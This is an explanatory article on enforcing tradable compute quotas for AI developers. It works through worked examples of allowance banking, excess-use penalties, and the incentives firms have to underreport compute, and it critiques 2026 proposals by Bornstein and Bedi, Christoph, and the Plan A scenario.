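# Enforcing tradable compute quotas: banking, penalties and underreporting

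## How a tradable compute quota works and what enforcement has to do

A tradable compute quota is a limit on how much computation AI developers may use in a period, usually a year. A regulator divides the total into allowances, which developers can buy, sell and save. The system is modelled on cap-and-trade for pollution. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) uses the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, as its precedent. News reports up to early December 2026 describe bills, academic plans and several other kinds of limit on chips and data centres, but no tradable compute quota in force in any country.

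Enforcement is the difficult part because the developer knows better than anyone else how much computation it used and keeps most of the records, although computation also leaves traces such as heat, electricity bills and log files. Penalties and saved allowances both depend on a figure for that use, so their value depends on who supplies the figure and who can check it.

### What compute is and why anyone would regulate it

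Compute, in this field, means the computation used to train or run an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed. Data-centre operators more often count in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Chips differ in performance, so adding up GPU-hours across a company requires a common unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100, and a conversion rate for every other type of chip.

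Developers use compute for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests or do work. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but the total across all answers is large. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, its figure for OpenAI, inference would take roughly 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, close to its figure for training one of the largest models (approaching 10<sup>27</sup>). A quota on only one of the two activities would leave a great deal of compute outside the limit and give developers a reason to misreport the limited activity as the other.

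Compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which are information and easy to copy. Compute needs chips, buildings and electricity, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that follow from this. Compute is detectable, because large training runs draw a lot of power in one place; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a government that wants to trace chips has only a few companies to ask. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only developer of a machine needed to make them.

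Christoph adds that cloud companies already track customers' usage to the GPU-hour for billing, which he likens to measuring carbon at the smokestack. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bill exists only where one company sells compute to another. Ansari points out that a provider's records cover only its own machines. They miss data centres that developers run for themselves, and they do not add up the usage of a customer who rents from several providers. For much of the compute that matters most, the usage record could be a log that the regulated firm wrote.

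### One firm's year

Before the year begins, the regulator sets a cap on the total compute that all regulated firms together may use. If the cap is 1,000 units, where a unit might be a million H100-hours, the regulator issues 1,000 allowances, each good for one unit of use, and gives them away or sells them at auction. During the year, the firms use compute and trade allowances with each other.

After the year ends, each firm reports its compute use. An outside party verifies the report, and the firm then surrenders one allowance for every unit. A firm with allowances left over can bank them, which means keeping them for a later year. A firm that reports more use than it has allowances for pays an excess-use penalty on each missing unit. Some designs add a make-good rule, which requires the firm to also surrender the missing allowances later, so that paying the penalty does not exempt it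 from the cap.

An invented firm, Tern, received 100 allowances and used 110 units of compute. Allowances trade at $10 each, and the penalty for excess use is $30 a unit, with a make-good rule. Tern has three ways to deal with the 10 extra units.

| What Tern does | Use it reports | Allowances it surrenders | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ten allowances | 110 | 110 | $100 |
| Pays the penalty | 110 | 100 | $300, and ten allowances owed next year |
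| Hides ten units | 100 | 100 | Nothing, unless someone finds the ten units |

If the price stays at $10, the ten allowances that Tern owes next year will cost it another $100, bringing the total cost of falling short and reporting it honestly to $400. At these prices, buying enough allowances now is cheaper, so Tern will buy them, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

If the regulator decides that $30 is too lenient and raises the penalty to $300, reporting the shortfall will cost Tern $3,000 plus the allowances. Hiding the ten units, as in the bottom row, will still cost nothing if nobody finds them. The higher penalty therefore makes honest reporting less attractive without deterring underreporting. Deterrence depends on the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone finds and proves a given hidden unit, and on what Tern pays when that happens.

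Tern could also gain from a false report without being short of allowances. Suppose it held 100 allowances and used exactly 100 units, but reported 90. It would keep ten allowances that it should have surrendered, which it could sell for $100 or bank for a later year. No firm would owe an excess-use penalty and the regulator's accounts would balance, but total use would exceed the cap by ten units once somebody used those allowances. Banking is useful because Tern may need less compute this year than next, but it also turns an undetected false report into a valid-looking right to use compute later.

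### Used, reported and established

Everything in Tern's year turns on three quantities that are easy to run together. Actual use is what the machines did: 110 units. Reported use is what Tern wrote down: 100. Established use is what a verifier can prove. Suppose the verifier compares cloud invoices and electricity bills with Tern's report and can show that Tern used at least 104 units, but cannot account for the rest. The regulator can then charge Tern on:

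chargeable excess = max(reported use, established use) − allowances surrendered

which here is 104 − 100, or four units. The other six cost Tern nothing. Actual use, the quantity that the cap exists to limit, does not appear in the formula at all.

The law also has to set what Tern pays for the four units the verifier found. If it charges the same $30 that Tern would have paid for honestly reporting its excess use, Tern loses nothing by lying, even when it is caught. It therefore helps to have a separate term, the misreporting sanction, for the total a firm pays on each hidden unit that is discovered. This sanction can include the ordinary penalty, a fine for the false report, and other charges.

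A firm can report 110 units of compute as 100 by undercounting the compute that auditors can see or by hiding some of it from them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a different scheme, in which auditors check how AI companies divide their compute between purposes, but the auditors' job he describes also applies here. They have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the company's claims and that no compute exists outside their view. Tern could defeat the first check by deleting log entries or by giving its newest chips too low a conversion rate. It could defeat the second by renting machines through a company that the auditors have never heard of. Good logs help against tampering, but they don't help auditors find a data centre that was never logged.

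When a quota covers only some uses of compute, the regulator also has to check how firms label their use. If the cap covers only inference, Tern gains as much by calling inference "training" as by hiding the chip that ran it. The false label gains Tern nothing if the cap covers all compute, since both uses count.

Some of the gap between actual and reported use may not be due to dishonesty. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the field has no agreed standard for measuring even training compute. Most estimates count only the final training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts work such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model for particular tasks). Two developers who used identical machines in the same way could therefore report quite different totals in good faith. A quota law would have to define what counts as a unit before a regulator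 could call any report false.

Existing AI rules offer little to build on for verifying compute use. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. That may be tolerable for a rule like the AI Act's, which attaches extra duties to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because a developer far above that threshold gains nothing by underreporting its compute by a tenth. Under a quota, however, every unreported unit saves the price of an allowance, so a developer has a reason to underreport at any level of use.

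### Limits on use, on training runs and on chips

Politicians and researchers have proposed several kinds of limits on compute, which would require quite different checks. The kind of quota described so far limits a firm's total compute use over a year, so Tern cannot avoid it by splitting one large job into ten small ones.

Unlike a quota, a cap on the size of a single training run doesn't require adding up a developer's total compute use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would impose roughly this kind of cap in its opening phase. The House bill would halt work on systems that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.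 Developers could train as many models as they liked below that threshold, so the verifier would have to recognise when several apparently separate runs are really one. Neither bill has become law, but Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

Governments can also limit the chips that a firm owns or has access to. A US rule of 16 November 2026 comes close to this. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The advantage of such a limit is that an inspector can count chips without knowing how they were used. But the number of chips determines only the maximum compute a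 firm can use. Running all year, 760 chips deliver about 6.7 million GPU-hours, or half that if they are idle half the time. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports bans on new data centres in numerous jurisdictions. These are looser still, because they don't restrict existing data centres or the chips inside them. None of these measures gives a firm a yearly amount of compute that it could trade or bank.

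### Who wants a limit, and why compute is a poor measure of risk

Four groups want compute limited, for different reasons:

- Energy: environmental campaigners object to the electricity and water that data centres consume and to the pollution they cause, as Kirsten Stade argues in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), and Stan (2026), in *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed*, reports a similar worry about power from Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor.
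- Competition: Bornstein and Bedi think that the cost of large-scale compute shuts out academics and smaller companies, and they want efficient firms to earn money by selling spare allowances.
- Safety: Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, want advanced development to stop until a regulator can review models for dangerous capabilities.
- A slower pace: Lifland wants to delay the date at which AI reaches any given level of capability, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would do so by capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable.

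A verifier needs very different information depending on which of these motives is behind the quota. Electricity use can be read from the meter at the data centre without knowing what the chips were computing, but a quota meant to slow research requires knowing what each job was for, which is much harder to establish from outside.

The main objection to compute quotas is that compute is a poor measure of risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, which broadly favours using compute in regulation, gives several reasons. One is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. The article cites research in which nine months of improvement had the same effect as doubling the training compute. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute would achieve after three years what sixteen times as much achieved at the start. A quota in FLOP would have to shrink steadily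 to hold capabilities constant, and an allowance banked in the first year could train a much more capable model by the fourth. Another reason is that methods applied after training can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase.

Some dangerous systems also need very little compute. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, normally avoids toxic molecules. When it was set to search for them instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. No plausible cap on total compute would have prevented this.

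The article answers this objection by treating compute as a filter. A large amount of compute triggers a closer review of the model, and what happens next depends on the results. A quota can't use this answer as easily, because it restricts the amount of compute itself. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and would vary the number of permits a developer needs according to independent safety evaluations, but this brings back some of the judgement that a simple physical count was supposed to avoid. The objection hardly matters to people who worry about electricity, because they want to limit the power that the chips draw.

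## Two proposals: allowances for inference and risk-weighted permits for training

Two proposals from 2026 borrow from carbon markets. Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to use less electricity and would limit only inference, while Christoph would limit only the largest training runs so that developers train powerful models more safely. The plans also differ on who receives allowances, what an allowance measures and what happens to a firm that breaks the rules. Neither includes a penalty rate or a method for measuring use.

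### Free allowances for inference

The first plan comes from *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, which the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists as a position paper. Bornstein and Bedi leave training out because they think a limit on all computation would be unrealistic and would damage research. Inference is also the main source of revenue for companies such as OpenAI, and Bornstein and Bedi cite research that attributes an outsized share of AI's emissions to it. Their limit covers only models that companies run for consumers, so it would presumably exclude the copies that a developer runs for its own engineers. That could leave most of a developer's compute unregulated. In an example breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for research on more capable models.

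Companies would get their allowances free. If they had to buy them, Bornstein and Bedi fear, they would move to countries without a quota. Giving every company the same number would also be unfair, they argue, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and a newer company such as Harvey AI has far fewer. So they take a formula from carbon markets that ties the number to a firm's size:

A = O × B × C

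A is the number of allowances the firm receives, O is its output, and B is a benchmark for how efficiently a firm should produce that output. For a steelmaker in a carbon market, O is tons of steel and B is the carbon dioxide an efficient plant emits per ton. For an AI company, O is the number of FLOPs it uses and B is the electricity an efficient company needs per FLOP. Existing carbon markets set the benchmark at 90% of the industry average or at the level of the best tenth of producers. C is an assistance factor that the regulator normally sets at one but can adjust for each firm, for example by raising it for a firm that runs on clean power.

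Suppose a firm's output (O) is 100 units of compute, the benchmark (B) is one unit of electricity per unit of compute, and C is one. The firm gets 100 allowances. If its chips use only 0.9 units of electricity per unit of compute, it needs 90 allowances for the same output and can sell or bank the other ten. If they use 1.2 units, it must obtain another 20. The firm's surplus at unchanged output is O × (B × C − E), where E is the electricity it needs per unit of compute.

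Two equally efficient firms therefore earn very different amounts if one is much larger. The scheme also covers only companies above some level of FLOP use, so a university lab or start-up below that level would receive no allowances to sell, even though the plan is partly meant to help academics and small companies.

Nobody could enforce the formula without first correcting its units. Bornstein and Bedi describe an allowance as a unit of power, such as one megawatt, and the benchmark as watts per FLOP. But a watt measures the rate of electricity use, and a yearly quota needs a total. A data centre that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. A firm can save the right to a megawatt-hour it didn't use, but it's hard to say what saving a megawatt would mean. The simplest fix is to treat every allowance as an amount of energy.

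Their mathematical model, however, counts allowances in FLOPs, which causes a second problem. An allowance for one megawatt-hour covers twice as many FLOPs for a firm whose chips are twice as efficient. When that firm sells the allowance to a less efficient one, total electricity use stays the same and total computation falls. The regulator has to decide whether to hold electricity use or computation fixed. Electricity is easier to measure, but a meter reading doesn't separate inference from training.

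Companies can buy and sell allowances throughout the year and bank any surplus for later periods, with no limit on how many they save or for how long.

Bornstein and Bedi are equally brief about penalties. A company that uses more than its allowances cover would face a "harsh" penalty and a tax, both of unspecified size. They also mention that a regulator could lower the assistance factor, C, of a firm that broke the rules in the previous year. For a firm with 100 allowances, cutting C from 1 to 0.9 would take away ten allowances a year, worth $100 at a price of $10. A larger firm would lose more, but the loss would be the same for an excess of one unit or fifty unless the regulator varied the cut. The cut would also leave fewer allowances for a firm that may already have had too few.

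Their survey of other instruments outlines a deposit scheme, which might be easier to enforce. Before training a model, a company would pay a sum proportional to its expected energy use, and it would get part of the money back if it showed that the training was efficient. The regulator would already hold the money, so a company with poor records would lose out on the refund.

### What the two theorems prove

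Bornstein and Bedi claim that companies "provably" use fewer FLOPs under their system. The proof takes only a few lines. A firm uses x FLOPs in a year. More computation gives better performance, which they express as a lower loss (a measure of a model's error) of 1/x<sup>k</sup>. The number k sets how quickly the loss falls. Each FLOP costs the firm an amount a for electricity, cooling and equipment. Without a quota, the firm chooses x to make this as large as possible:

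u(x) = −1/x<sup>k</sup> − ax

One more FLOP lowers the loss by k/x<sup>k+1</sup> and costs a. The firm keeps adding computation until the two are equal, which gives the first theorem:

x* = (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, that is the square root of 100, so the firm uses 10 units.

Now the firm has allowances for F units of computation and can sell y of them at a price b. A negative y means that it buys. Its aim becomes:

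u(x, y) = −1/x<sup>k</sup> − ax + by, with x + y no greater than F

The model covers a single year, so an unused allowance is worthless at the end of it and the firm sells everything it doesn't need. That makes y equal to F − x. Substituting this into the aim gives −1/x<sup>k</sup> − (a + b)x + bF. The last term is a fixed sum of money that doesn't depend on what the firm does. The rest is the original problem with a + b in place of a, because every FLOP the firm uses now also costs it the sale of an allowance. The second theorem follows:

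x* = (k/(a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> and y* = F − x*

If b is also 0.01, use falls to the square root of 50, or 7.07 units. A firm with ten allowances sells the remaining 2.93 and ends up better off than without the quota. Its u rises from −0.200 to −0.183 because the sales income and the savings on computing costs together outweigh the lost performance. A firm with only five allowances also uses 7.07 units, but it has to buy 2.07 allowances and ends up worse off than without the quota, with u at −0.233.

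The expression for x* doesn't include F, the number of allowances, so in this model a generous allocation makes a firm richer without increasing its use. Only the price b reduces use, and the model doesn't derive b from supply and demand. Bornstein and Bedi set it at 0.01 in one set of plots and at √a in another.

The result looks much weaker once the price has to come from a market. If every firm were like the one in the example, each would have ten allowances and want to sell 2.93 of them at a price of 0.01. With no buyers, the price would drop to zero and every firm would go back to using 10 units. To get a positive price, the regulator has to issue fewer allowances than firms would otherwise use. When all firms are identical and k = 1, the price that balances the market is 1/F² − a, so eight allowances each would give a price of about 0.0056, and 7.07 each would give 0.01. The theorem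 proves that a positive price for computation reduces its use, but whether this scheme would produce a positive price depends on the allocation formula.

The model also leaves out customers. Its performance term comes from research on how AI models improve with size and data, but the amount of inference a company does depends largely on how many customers it has. More importantly for enforcement, firms in the model can't break the rules. They always stay within their permits (x + y ≤ F) and file no reports that they could falsify, so the theorems can't show how large a penalty or how much checking the system would need.

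### Whether the formula caps anything

In an ordinary cap-and-trade system, the regulator sets the total number of allowances first and then divides it among firms. Under the formula A = O × B × C, the regulator instead calculates each firm's allowances from that firm's own output, regardless of what other firms receive, and the total is whatever these allowances add up to. The regulator therefore issues more allowances as firms do more computation.

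Total FLOPs can grow even as the benchmark falls, because a lower benchmark only means less electricity per FLOP. If the benchmark falls by 20% a year while output grows by 50%, the number of allowances still rises by 20% a year. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and they conclude that total FLOPs will fall with it. Yet they point out that credit programmes, a looser relative of cap-and-trade in which firms earn credits for beating a baseline, let total emissions rise in a growing economy, and their own formula has the same weakness.

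A firm can also raise its future allocation by using more. The proposal gives the EU's two-year rolling average as an example of how to measure output. Suppose Tern, the invented firm from the earlier example, exactly meets the benchmark and has been using 100 units a year. It then raises its use to 110 units a year and keeps it there, while the benchmark doesn't change.

| Year | Tern uses | Allowances from a two-year average | Missing allowances |
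|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Second | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Third and after | 110 | 110 | 0 |

Tern needs fifteen allowances, bought or taken from its savings, to cover a permanent increase of ten units a year. At $10 each, this is a one-time cost of $150, whereas under a fixed allocation Tern would pay $100 every year.

This feedback also removes much of the reduction in use that the second theorem predicts. Each extra unit Tern uses requires one allowance now and earns it half an allowance in each of the next two years. If Tern values those later allowances at 90% of today's price, the net charge on an extra unit is a tenth of b. In the model, a charge of 0.001 reduces use from 10 units to 9.5, whereas the theorem's charge of 0.01 reduces it to 7.07.

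The formula also gives firms a reason to lie, and before the system begins the lie costs them nothing. Suppose Tern ran 100 units of inference in the years that set its first allocation, but reports 120 by counting 20 units of training as inference. It receives 120 allowances. In the first year of the quota it again runs 100 units of inference, but reports 90 by calling ten of them training. It surrenders 90 allowances and has 30 left over, which it can sell for $300 or bank. Tern hides no machines and its electricity meter is accurate throughout, so a verifier could catch it only by establishing which jobs were training and which were inference.

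Once the system is running, it would help to use the same reported figure for both allocation and surrender. If Tern then hid ten units, it would save ten allowances this year and lose five in each of the next two, so it would gain only a delay. Honest firms would have equally little reason to cut their use, as the table shows. But in Bornstein and Bedi's version, allocation depends on FLOPs and surrender depends on electricity. A firm can exaggerate its FLOPs and understate its electricity to look unusually efficient, which the plan is supposed to reward. A verifier could at least reject figures that no existing chip could achieve.

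A regulator could restore a real cap by scaling all allocations down to a fixed total. Tern's false baseline would then take allowances from its competitors, who would have a reason to complain. The regulator could instead use grandfathering, in which a firm gets a fixed fraction of its use in some past period. Tern could still exaggerate its use in that period, but only once. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking because grandfathering does less to encourage investment in efficient technology.

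### Risk-weighted permits for large training runs

Christoph's plan does start with a total. The regulator decides which training runs are "high-stakes", using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and caps the compute available for all of them together in a given period. Developers obtain permits in units of compute and can trade them. He expects auctions to raise money, which could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. Auctions would also remove the problem of false baselines, because a developer that has to buy every permit gains nothing by exaggerating its past use.

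The number of permits a developer needs depends on a risk multiplier:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would inform the multiplier, which would be lower for developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse. Christoph gives no values, so suppose a careful developer has a multiplier of 0.8 and a careless one has 1.5. For a run of 100 units, the first needs 80 permits and the second 150. If permits cost $10 each, better safeguards would save the second developer up to $700 on that run, which is the incentive Christoph wants to create.

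It also means the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. A total of 1,000 permits covers 1,250 units if the average multiplier is 0.8 and about 667 if it is 1.5. A safety regulator may want this, since it allows more training when training is safer. But if evaluators became more lenient, developers could train more without any change to the official cap.

The multiplier also affects the incentive to cheat. Hiding one unit of compute saves the careful developer $8 and the careless one $15, so the developers with the worst safeguards gain the most from underreporting. Purely random audits would deter these developers the least, so the regulator would do better to audit developers with high multipliers more often. It would also have to watch for false evidence about safeguards, which could save a developer as many permits as false evidence about compute.

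Timing is another difficulty, because evaluators can test a model's dangerous abilities only after the developer has used the compute to train it. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's earlier models and security practices, then correct it after the tests. A developer whose model tested badly would then owe more permits for a training run it had already completed.

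Christoph admits that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold. If a run needs permits for all of its compute once it reaches 100 units, a run of 99 units needs none and a run of 100 needs 100 (at a multiplier of one), so the 100th unit costs $1,000. Requiring permits only for the compute above the threshold would remove that jump, but a developer could still save 50 permits by describing one run of 150 units as two of 75.

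Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. He doesn't want to police every run as it happens, and thinks it is enough to make obeying the rules cheaper than evading them. That standard is sensible, but he gives no audit rate or penalty size, so readers can't check whether his system would meet it. Escalating penalties also suit frequent offences, but a developer may do only a few high-stakes runs in several years. The first one it hides could be the dangerous one, so the penalty for a first offence would already have to be large.

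He lists other difficulties, including how to define a high-stakes run and how to keep the monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. He answers that financial regulators already deal with similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. The comparison shows that governments can run a system of risk weights. It is less reassuring about gaming, because he says bank regulators still face that problem.

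### Plan A and permits for hardware

A third scheme from 2026 would cap the hardware itself. It appears in *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which Semafor describes as led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and participating countries use tradable permits to limit the growth of their computing hardware and robots.

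Accounts of the scenario's growth limit differ. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which countries let their combined production of robots and compute grow fourfold each year. By 2032 in the scenario, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalent chips and 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a cap on growth of one doubling a year, whose proceeds fund a dividend to citizens. After three years, the first rule allows 64 times the starting amount, compared with eight times under the second.

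To escape such a cap, a firm would have to hide chips or the factories that make them, because relabelling its jobs wouldn't work. Plan A therefore confines AI-run industry to special zones monitored like data centres. The LessWrong reviewer largely endorses the plan but has become less sure that governments could suppress secret projects, because the argument depends on guesses about how much compute such a project would need.

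The reviewer also expects countries to fight over their shares of the robot cap. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country has when the agreement begins. Basing shares on existing stocks would also create Tern's baseline problem between governments, because each country would have a reason to build up or exaggerate its stock before the count.

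The cap could also expand to cover consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a secret project might need 5–10% of all the computers in the world, which nobody could assemble unnoticed. But if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A suggests that governments might have to bring consumer chips into cap-and-trade, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or both.

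An economic argument for putting permits on hardware comes from Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), whose *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys state-issued compute and robot permits alongside taxes on capital, chips and AI output. In their model of an economy where AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as chips and robots eventually earns nearly all income, while the share going to AI services shrinks towards zero. A charge on AI output would then raise less and less revenue. They add that owners can manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the rental price of capital.

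### Whether firms should be able to save compute allowances

Bornstein and Bedi allow unlimited banking, and Christoph doesn't mention it. Whether to allow banking matters more for compute than the carbon comparison suggests, partly because compute is hard to store. Time on an idle chip is lost, but a banked allowance lets its holder compute later, on whatever chips exist by then. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that exchanges are planning contracts on the future price of GPU time, but these concern compute rather than quotas.

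With banking and a fixed yearly cap, the regulator can promise only this:

total use up to any date ≤ total allowances issued up to that date

Without banking, a regulator can guarantee that use stays within the cap every year. Whether it needs that guarantee depends on the aim of the quota.

The first promise is nearly enough for someone who wants to limit the total electricity that AI consumes. If the cap is 1,000 units a year for five years, firms use at most 5,000 units over the period, whether or not they bank allowances. Banking can only delay that use, which causes trouble mainly for the electricity grid. If many firms save allowances for two years and use them all in the third, demand that year could exceed what power stations can supply.

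Banking could, however, defeat the purpose of a cap on large training runs, at least if the danger lies in the size of the biggest run. A developer that buys 100 permits a year and saves them all can carry out a run of 500 units in the fifth year. It might also have enough chips for the run, because Christoph's cap doesn't cover inference. The developer could build data centres to serve customers and switch them to training when it had enough permits.

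Banning banking wouldn't fully solve this. Permits are tradable, so under a cap of 1,000 units, one developer could buy every permit and use them all on one run. Banking would let it add permits saved from earlier years. A regulator that wants to limit the largest run therefore needs a separate ceiling on run size, whether or not it allows banking.

Better chips make the problem worse if allowances are in units of electricity. Suppose that chips do 30% more computation per unit of electricity each year. An allowance saved from the first year to the fifth then permits 2.9 times as much computation as it would have in the first year. Using all five years' allowances in the fifth year would permit 14 times as much computation as using the first year's allowances immediately. These figures exclude gains from better software, which can also be large. Bornstein and Bedi cite figures from Google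 showing that emissions per prompt fell more than thirtyfold, although cleaner electricity may account for part of the fall. Counting allowances in FLOPs would account for better chips but not for better algorithms.

The risk from banking also depends on how fast the cap grows. Under a constant cap, saving a whole year's allowances doubles what firms can use the next year. If the cap grows fourfold a year, as in one account of Plan A, the saved allowances add only a quarter. Banking is therefore most dangerous when a government keeps tightening its cap.

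A regulator could restrict banking in three main ways. It could make allowances expire after a fixed time, reduce their value each year, or cap how many a firm may hold. The table compares these options for a firm that receives 100 allowances a year, saves as many as it can and uses them all in the fifth year.

| Rule for saved allowances | Most the firm can spend in year five |
|---|---|
| No limit | 500 |
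| Expire at the end of the year after issue | 200 |
| Lose 23% of their value each year | 317 |
| No more than 50 saved at any time | 150 |

The 23% discount offsets the assumed improvement in chips, since 1 divided by 1.3 is about 0.77. A saved allowance therefore covers as much computation in the fifth year as it did when it was new, so a firm gains no extra computation by waiting. But the firm can still put five years' worth of computation into one run. Discounting suits a regulator worried about allowances covering more computation over time, while a holding limit suits one worried about a sudden large run. To enforce a holding limit, the regulator would have to know which firms own which others, because a firm could otherwise leave its extra allowances with a subsidiary.

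Expiry also creates problems, because firms with allowances about to lapse will try to sell them cheaply or run jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Without banking, the allowance price could fall close to zero in a year with too many allowances and jump in a year with too few. Demand for compute already swings sharply. Semafor quotes data from the start-up Ornn showing that the price of renting an H100 rose by 63% in a month. Firms gain most from hiding use when allowances are expensive. If Tern had saved ten allowances from a quiet year, it could have covered its ten extra units without buying anything, paying a penalty or lying.

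Modest banking may therefore be justified even under a safety quota, provided the saved allowances are genuine. If a verifier discovers in the fourth year that Tern underreported in the first, Tern may already have sold the surplus allowances to a firm that bought them in good faith. Cancelling them would punish the buyer, but leaving them valid would let total use exceed the cap. The regulator could avoid much of this problem by freezing surplus allowances until a verifier has checked the report that produced them. Tern would have to wait for its money, but the regulator could cancel any false surplus before another firm used it.

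## When a penalty prevents excess use and when it produces false reports

Freezing a surplus gives a verifier time to check a report, but few regulators could have the resources to check every report closely. They have to make honest reporting more profitable than lying, even for a firm that would probably get away with a lie. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in crime and pollution. Their simplest models assume that a firm weighs only expected cost, which is the sum it might have to pay multiplied by the chance of paying it. These models leave out guilt about lying and any fear of a large but unlikely fine beyond its expected cost.

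### The cheapest way to cover one more unit

Tern, the invented firm, has the same three options as before for a unit of compute that it has no allowance for. Buying an allowance costs the market price, p, and admitting the excess costs the excess-use penalty, f. Hiding the unit costs, on average, the misreporting sanction, G, multiplied by the detection probability, q. Tern chooses whichever option is cheapest:

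cost of one more unit = min(p, f, qG)

For Tern to buy the allowance, two conditions have to hold:

p ≤ f and p ≤ qG

If the penalty for reported excess use is lower than the allowance price, Tern will pay the penalty instead of buying allowances. It will underreport its use if the expected sanction for hiding a unit is lower than the price of an allowance. With allowances at $10 and a detection probability of 0.1, the sanction G must therefore be at least $100 per hidden unit. A $60 sanction would cost Tern only $6 per hidden unit on average, so it would save $4 a unit by lying instead of buying allowances.

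The detection probability, q, can be as low as 0.1 even when auditors are diligent. Heyes (1994) points out that an inspector may miss a violation, or may notice it without gathering enough evidence for a penalty. If a regulator audits half of all firms, its auditors notice a given hidden unit 40% of the time, and they can prove half of what they notice, then q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. Compliance also depends on what the firm believes. In *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, Lappi derives a compliance condition for a pollution market that uses the firm's subjective probability of an audit. A developer that thinks nobody knows about its rented data centre will behave as if q were zero, even if a former employee has already told the regulator.

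Suppose that every firm is short and no allowances are for sale. Tern's only honest option is to admit the excess, so hiding a unit must cost at least f on average to keep Tern honest. G must therefore reach $300 if f is $30, and $600 if the regulator doubles f to $60. If the regulator doubled f but left G at $300, an honest Tern would start hiding its excess, because admitting a unit would cost $60 and hiding it would still cost only $30 on average.

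| Tern's situation | Cheapest honest option | G needed if q is 0.1 | G needed if q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances for sale at $10 | $10 | $100 | $20 |
| None for sale, f is $30 | $30 | $300 | $60 |
| None for sale, f is $30, and Tern owes a $10 allowance next year | $40 | $400 | $80 |
| None for sale, f is $60 | $60 | $600 | $120 |

The third row includes a make-good rule, which makes admitting the excess more expensive for Tern, so the sanction needed for truthful reporting is also higher.

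A higher excess-use penalty doesn't always encourage lying. While allowances are plentiful at $10, Tern will buy one whether f is $30 or $60. The problem arises in years of shortage, when firms are also most likely to need the option of paying the penalty. Without a make-good rule, f caps the allowance price, since no firm would pay $40 for an allowance when it could pay a $30 penalty. Raising f lets the price rise further in a shortage, so a firm saves more on each unit it hides.

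*Enforcing Emissions Trading when Emissions Permits are Bankable* (Stranlund, Costello and Chavez, 2005) proposes tying G, the penalty for false reports, to the permit price. If G is always ten times the price, a detection probability of 0.1 is enough whether permits cost $10 or $50. In a year with no trades, the regulator would need another reference point, most obviously the cost of admitting an excess unit.

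### What cheap hiding does to total use

In the worked example of Bornstein and Bedi's model, a firm used 10 units of compute without a quota and 7.07 units when an allowance cost 0.01. If the firm can instead hide a unit at an expected cost of 0.002, that figure takes the place of the allowance price. With k = 1 and computing costs of 0.01 per unit, use becomes:

x* = (1/(0.01 + 0.002))<sup>1/2</sup> = 9.13

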